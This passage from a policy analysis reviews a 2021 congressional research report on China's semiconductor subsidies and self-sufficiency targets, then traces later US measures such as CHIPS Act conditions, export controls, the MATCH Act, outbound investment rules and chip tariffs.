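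The second objection misstates the finding. The OECD attributed almost 60% of Chinese companies' gains in global market share to subsidies, compared with 22% for all companies that gained share, which leaves about 40% of the Chinese gains to other factors. A better criticism is that governments may favour companies that are already growing, which could make subsidies look more effective than they are. The 60% figure also covers all 15 industries together, so it does not show how much subsidies have helped Chinese chipmakers.

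The ministry's argument about definitions is stronger. WTO rules cover grants, tax relief and cheap government loans, but governments disagree about when a state-owned bank is acting for the state. The OECD acknowledges that there is no internationally agreed way to calculate the subsidy in a loan.

Zhu and Guo (2026) focused on these loans in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They work at the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Chinese think tank whose core members include government experts. According to them, the OECD treats the loan prime rate, China's reference rate for bank lending, as the lowest rate a good borrower could get. Yet in March 2026, banks made 48.8% of loans below that rate and 41.9% above it. If the OECD's estimated market rate is too high, the OECD will mistake ordinary loans for subsidized ones.

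This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show what a commercial lender would have charged. State banks make most corporate loans in China, so their typical rate may itself be low for policy reasons.

Zhu and Guo also write that without these loans, Chinese companies would have received no more than manufacturers elsewhere. In the 2024 figures, removing the disputed loans narrows the gap a great deal, especially with North America, but does not close it. Loans made up 1.7 of the 3.1 percentage points, which leaves 1.4 points in grants and tax breaks. That is slightly above the North American total of 1.2% and nearly three times the European total, even though those totals include loans.

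Zhu and Guo's complaint about sample size is weaker. The OECD's 525 companies include 147 Chinese ones, while Zhu and Guo used the accounts of more than 5,300 companies listed in mainland China. But many of those companies are in construction, transport and other industries that have little to do with chips. When Zhu and Guo looked at electric vehicles, batteries, solar power and chips, they used 57 companies. A few large companies also dominate chip sales, so a small sample can cover most of the industry.

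Zhu and Guo's evidence on SMIC is more relevant. Government subsidies to SMIC fell from nearly 5% of its revenue in 2018 to 2.3% in 2025, and from more than three times its net profit to 22% of it. SMIC therefore depends less on grants than it did, but the subsidies reported in a company's accounts would not normally include a tax holiday or the Big Fund's share purchases. Zhu and Guo describe share finance as a market-based choice and do not separate private buyers from the state. That distinction is important for chipmakers because the 2019 study found that much of SMIC's support came from the state as a shareholder.

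### The 70% and 80% targets

Sutter measures China's ambitions by its self-sufficiency rate, the share of its chip demand met by production in China. She writes that the June 2014 guidelines set a target of 70% by 2025, and that China raised it in 2019 to 80% by 2030 as part of Made in China 2025. In August 2026, CRS instead attributed the 80% goal to the 2014 plans.

Neither account fits the Chinese documents well. The 2014 guidelines set goals for revenue and technology but no self-sufficiency rate. The 70% target comes from Made in China 2025 and applies to core components and key materials in general. Neither document sets an 80% target for chips.

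Sutter cites no Chinese document from 2019 for the increase to 80%. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, official public references to Made in China 2025 disappeared after the US government opened its Section 301 investigation in 2017, which makes a public revision in 2019 less likely. The 80% figure may come from the technical roadmaps that advisers drew up to accompany the plan, which gave figures for individual industries. If so, it was a planning goal rather than a legal requirement.

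Sutter's baseline is an estimate by the market-research firm IC Insights that production in China met about 16% of a $143.3 billion market, or about $23 billion worth of chips. Reaching 70% would have required producing about $100 billion worth, more than four times as much, even if demand had not grown.

These figures include foreign-owned plants. A memory chip that South Korea's SK Hynix makes in the Chinese city of Wuxi counts towards the 16%, although the profits and much of the know-how belong to a foreign company. IC Insights attributed only about $8.3 billion of production in 2020, or 6% of the market, to Chinese-owned companies. Sutter notes that the 80% target includes foreign companies' plants, but she does not give the 6% figure, which matters more than the 16% to a government that fears foreign export controls.

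China almost certainly missed the 70% target. IC Insights had forecast in January 2021 that the rate would reach only 19.4% by 2025. China may have done better than that, but its companies have 4.5% of global chip shipments, while the country buys at least a quarter of the world's chips. Even if those companies had exported nothing, they could have met at most 18% of Chinese demand. For China to reach 70%, foreign-owned plants there would have had to supply another 52%, compared with about 10% in 2020. The 4.5% excludes chips that Chinese foundries make for foreign brands, but these could not make up the difference.

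### China's share of mature-node chips

China has advanced much further in mature-node chips, which are cheaper and do not need the most advanced equipment. Its share of the market for 28 nm to 65 nm chips rose from 18% in 2020 to 31.5% in 2023, according to IC Insights figures that CRS cited in August 2026. Global mature-node capacity grew by 41.6% over the same years, and more than half of the growth was in China. The research firm TrendForce estimated that China produced 34% of all mature-node chips in 2024, and CRS expects that share to pass 38% by 2030. These estimates cover different ranges of chips, and some measure capacity rather than output, so they do not form a single trend. CRS does not separate Chinese-owned plants from foreign-owned ones.

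China can account for a third of mature-node production and still have a low self-sufficiency rate because mature-node chips are relatively inexpensive. They made up 88% of global chip sales by volume in 2023 but only 40% by value. China can make enormous numbers of them for cars and appliances while depending on imports for costly processors and memory.

The expansion came soon after the 2020 notice and its tax holidays, but other causes contributed in the same years. A worldwide chip shortage encouraged companies to build plants, and American export controls made it harder for Chinese chipmakers to move to smaller nodes. To isolate the notice's effect, researchers would need to know which plants claimed the tax holiday and whether their owners would have built them without it.

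## The options put to Congress and what the United States has done since

Sutter ends the 2021 report with four groups of steps that Congress "might consider", covering federal chip funding, research and open-source technology, exports of chipmaking equipment, and cooperation with allies. The United States has since acted in each area, most on equipment and least on open-source technology. There is no evidence that her report caused any of this, and Congress was already considering bills to fund the American chip industry when she wrote it.

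Sutter recommends none of the options she gives Congress, though some of the press took them for advice. Feng, in *US-China tech war*, an article in the South China Morning Post, wrote that CRS had "recommended" tighter controls on American chip equipment, and the headline said CRS was urging President Biden to team up with Japan and the EU. Sutter asks "whether additional conditions or controls are needed", and Congress could have answered no. Feng was still right about the direction of the options, which all involve more conditions, controls or joint action. None involves relaxing an existing control, and Sutter does not discuss what new controls would cost American companies.

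### Conditions on federal chip funding

Sutter was concerned that China could obtain American taxpayer-funded know-how at any point between the first research and the final product. She suggested that any new funding might need conditions covering the whole supply chain and the full life of a technology.

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. The law limits how much companies that receive awards can expand chip production in China, but they can keep running the plants they already have. CRS's 2026 brief overstates the restriction when it says that recipients may not produce chips below 28 nm in China for ten years. TSMC, which won a grant for its plants in Arizona, could go on making 16 nm chips in Nanjing. The Commerce Department's 2023 rules also allow some growth, up to 5% at an advanced plant and 10% at an older one.

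The law is more lenient at 28 nm and above. A recipient may build a new plant in China if it sells most of the plant's output there. A company could therefore accept an American grant, build a 28 nm plant in China, and claim China's ten-year tax holiday for it. The American law would prohibit a 27 nm plant, and a 40 nm plant would qualify for a shorter Chinese tax holiday.

Another condition, closer to what Sutter had in mind, lets the Commerce Department reclaim an award if the recipient knowingly does joint research on sensitive technology with certain Chinese entities or licenses such technology to them.

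The main objection came from companies with large plants in China, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of their memory there. South Korea's government asked the Commerce Department to loosen the 5% cap, but the department kept it. The conditions also bind only companies that take the money, so a company that values its Chinese expansion more than the grant can turn it down.

### Research and open-source technology

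Sutter's second option was to assess whether China's pursuit of American research and open-source technology called for more government oversight. The assessment would include the technical expertise that American companies share through open-source projects such as RISC-V.

In the 2022 law, Congress barred people who take part in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded research projects, and required researchers who apply for federal money to have security training. These rules address the recruitment that Sutter describes, but only in federally funded research.

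The United States has not imposed a general control on open-source chip design, though restrictions have been proposed. In October 2023, members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to restrict American cooperation with China on RISC-V. The department told them in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks. In its 2025 report on export controls, CRS still listed research, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff as parts of the supply chain open to China. In August 2026, CRS again listed access to research and open-source technology as something Congress could address.

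One reason for the inaction is that the government can't easily withdraw something already public. American export rules generally exempt published technology, and the organisation that maintains RISC-V moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020. If American engineers had to leave the project, Chinese companies would keep the specification and have more say over the next version. It would be more practical to restrict private help, such as an American company advising a Chinese one on a particular processor. Sutter's phrase "technical expertise" could cover such help, but she does not distinguish it from work on the public specification.

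China has other ways to encourage technology sharing. CRS reports that Chinese antitrust terms can require foreign chip companies to use open-source software. It also suggests that China may press for technology through the research centre Nvidia announced in Shanghai in 2025, but gives no evidence that this has happened.

### Chipmaking equipment and design software

Sutter raised the possibility of new export controls because China depends on foreign tools to build its plants. American sales of chipmaking equipment, tools and software to China had tripled since 2014, when China launched its national chip policy. She gave no dollar figures and did not say how much of the increase came from that policy. Global sales of chipmaking equipment nearly doubled between 2014 and 2020, according to the trade body SEMI, so some of the increase came from growth in the industry worldwide.

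The United States already had some controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put Huawei and other Chinese companies on the Entity List. In 2020 BIS also expanded the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. For example, a Taiwanese foundry that used American machines to make chips for Huawei now needed an American licence.

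The larger controls began in October 2022. The table, based on CRS's 2025 account, shows the main changes through September 2025.

| Date | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Controls on certain advanced chips and the equipment to make them | |
| 2023 | More equipment; Chinese design firms that use American software; Nvidia chips modified to pass the 2022 limits | Exemptions for some foreign-owned plants in China |
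| 2024 | High-bandwidth memory; tools used for both old and new nodes; more foreign-made equipment; 140 Chinese entities added to the Entity List | A new licence exception for some equipment |
| 2025 | 65 Chinese entities added in two rounds; Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China to lose their general permission to import American tools | Licence requirement for design software imposed, then dropped; Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 approved for sale |

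The design-software requirement lasted only weeks. BIS dropped it in July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. In August, BIS approved sales of the Nvidia and AMD chips on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Former officials complained that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue and trade concessions.

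CRS also describes many ways around the controls. ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American equipment. Two of the Chinese companies that BIS listed in September 2025 had allegedly passed controlled equipment to SMIC. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university. New controls take time to write, so Chinese companies can often buy machines before a rule takes effect. China bought about $50 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to SEMI, more than any other country.

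### Do the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

Critics argue that export controls encourage China to replace foreign tools with its own. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy the best American machine has little reason to try a worse local one. If it fears losing access to parts and repairs, it may start buying from the local supplier, which then gains revenue and experience.

CRS replies that China already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as its own become capable. The timing of China's tariff rules supports this. The rules, which end duty relief on materials and parts once a local product is good enough, date from March 2021, 19 months before the October 2022 controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Under such a quota, chipmakers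 must buy domestic equipment even if they are not worried about foreign supply.

But this only shows that China would have tried to replace foreign tools anyway, not that it would have done so as fast. Chinese-made tools accounted for about 35% of the equipment in Chinese plants in 2025. Critics take this as evidence that the controls have created a market for Chinese toolmakers, while supporters take it as evidence that Chinese plants still depend mostly on foreign equipment after three years of controls and more than a decade of state support.

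The effect of export controls probably differs by type of machine. Chinese companies make competitive tools for some steps, such as etching and cleaning, so a ban on foreign tools is likely to bring them customers. They are much further behind in lithography, which projects the circuit pattern onto a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Without them, Chinese foundries have had to make advanced chips on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, repeating steps at extra cost. Controls have therefore slowed China most where it had no substitute to buy. Researchers could measure the effect on substitution by comparing how quickly Chinese tools gained share in restricted and unrestricted types of equipment.

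### Joint rules and controls with allies

Sutter writes that Congress could encourage faster talks with Japan and the EU on rules against Chinese state subsidies, and could press for joint research and export controls with allies.

The subsidy talks among the United States, Japan and the EU have not produced binding rules. In January 2020, the three governments proposed that the WTO ban more kinds of subsidy, including unlimited state guarantees and some support for failing companies. They renewed their cooperation in November 2021. China could block a change to the WTO's general rules, and an agreement among the three would not bind China unless it joined. All three were also increasing their own chip subsidies, which made strict new rules less attractive to them.

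Export controls have gone further. In 2023, after negotiations with the United States, Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did so for some of ASML's DUV machines. The Dutch government had already kept EUV machines out of China. But the allied controls do not exactly match the American ones. If an American company cannot sell a tool to a Chinese plant but a Japanese or Dutch company can, the American company loses the sale and China still gets the tool.

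Members of Congress from both parties want to close this gap with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026. The bill aims to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves, according to the Senate Democrats' press release *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. As introduced, it would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If allies did not adopt equivalent controls within 150 days, the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to their equipment.

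ASML, for example, builds its machines in the Netherlands, but they contain American technology, including light sources made in California. The United States could therefore require an American licence to sell them to China, even if the Dutch government had approved the sale.

European governments object strongly to the MATCH Act. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said on November 26 that his country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would also send a letter (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen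 ASML*, 2026).

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Germany has its own stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which China's state news agency Xinhua summarized reporting by Politico, quoted EU trade chief Maros Sefcovic as saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He also said that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage.

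That last point does not answer the bill's supporters, because leakage means that controlled machines reach China illegally, and they are complaining about sales that Europe still allows. The stronger European argument is that the United States needs the Dutch government to enforce controls on ASML and watch for new gaps, and may get less help if it overrides Dutch decisions. The MATCH Act is also far from the "joint action and collaboration" in Sutter's option, although it has the same goal.

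The bill would also limit the American president, because BIS can reverse its own rules during trade talks, as it did with design software, but could not repeal a statute. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, noted that Congress was pushing for new restrictions while the Trump administration was loosening others, such as by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. China's embassy in Washington objected to the bills in July, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

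As of December 5, 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. Chow reported in July that the Senate version was set to include it along with two other chip bills. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip measures for the final package, according to a Politico item quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support removed an obstacle, but Congress could still change the MATCH Act's terms or leave it out.

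### American investment in Chinese chip companies

Sutter offers much less on investment. She raises the role of American "firms and capital" in building China's chip market as a broad question for Congress, but none of her options would restrict or even monitor American investment there.

President Biden took up the option of restricting American investment in Chinese technology in an executive order in August 2023, and the Treasury Department issued the detailed rule in October 2024. The rule bans Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, some kinds of artificial intelligence, or quantum technology. For less advanced chips, investors generally have to notify the Treasury but may go ahead. An American fund could still help pay for a 40 nm plant in China if it reported the deal. The rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares.

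Congress put outbound-investment controls into law in December 2025, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The law gave the Treasury 450 days, or until March 2027, to write new regulations, and added hypersonic technology and high-performance computing to the sectors the controls cover. A later president can no longer end the programme simply by revoking Biden's order.

Critics usually object that China has plenty of its own money. The three rounds of its Big Fund total about $99 billion, so a ban on American capital is unlikely to leave a favoured chipmaker short of funds. Supporters answer that American investors also bring management advice, contacts and credibility. This is a reasonable argument for restricting venture capital and joint ventures, and it explains why the rule is much looser on ordinary share trading.

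### The 2025 tariff decision

The United States has also used its trade law against China's chip policies, although Sutter's options do not include tariffs. In late 2024, the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation into China's effort to dominate the chip industry, focused on mature-node chips. On December 23, 2025, the office found that China's practices were unreasonable and harmed American commerce. It cited the Chinese government's "extraordinary control" over the industry and the risks of depending on China for chips used in cars, medical devices and defence.

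The new tariff on Chinese chips that resulted from the finding started at 0% and will rise on June 23, 2027, to a rate the U.S. Trade Representative has not yet announced, according to Diamond, a trade policy adviser at the law firm Thompson Hine. It is added to a 50% tariff from the 2018 investigation into technology transfer. An American company that imports $1 million of Chinese chips now owes $500,000 under the older tariff and nothing under the new one. CRS says the Trade Representative chose the delay while seeking a trade deal with China.

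The chip tariff does not apply to Chinese chips inside imported products such as washing machines, so even a high rate would miss many of them. CRS suggests that Congress could require tariffs on products containing Chinese chips, or press for the new chip tariff to start immediately. Tariffs on products would cover far more chips, but customs officers would need to know where the chips in each product came from, and a single car can contain more than a thousand.
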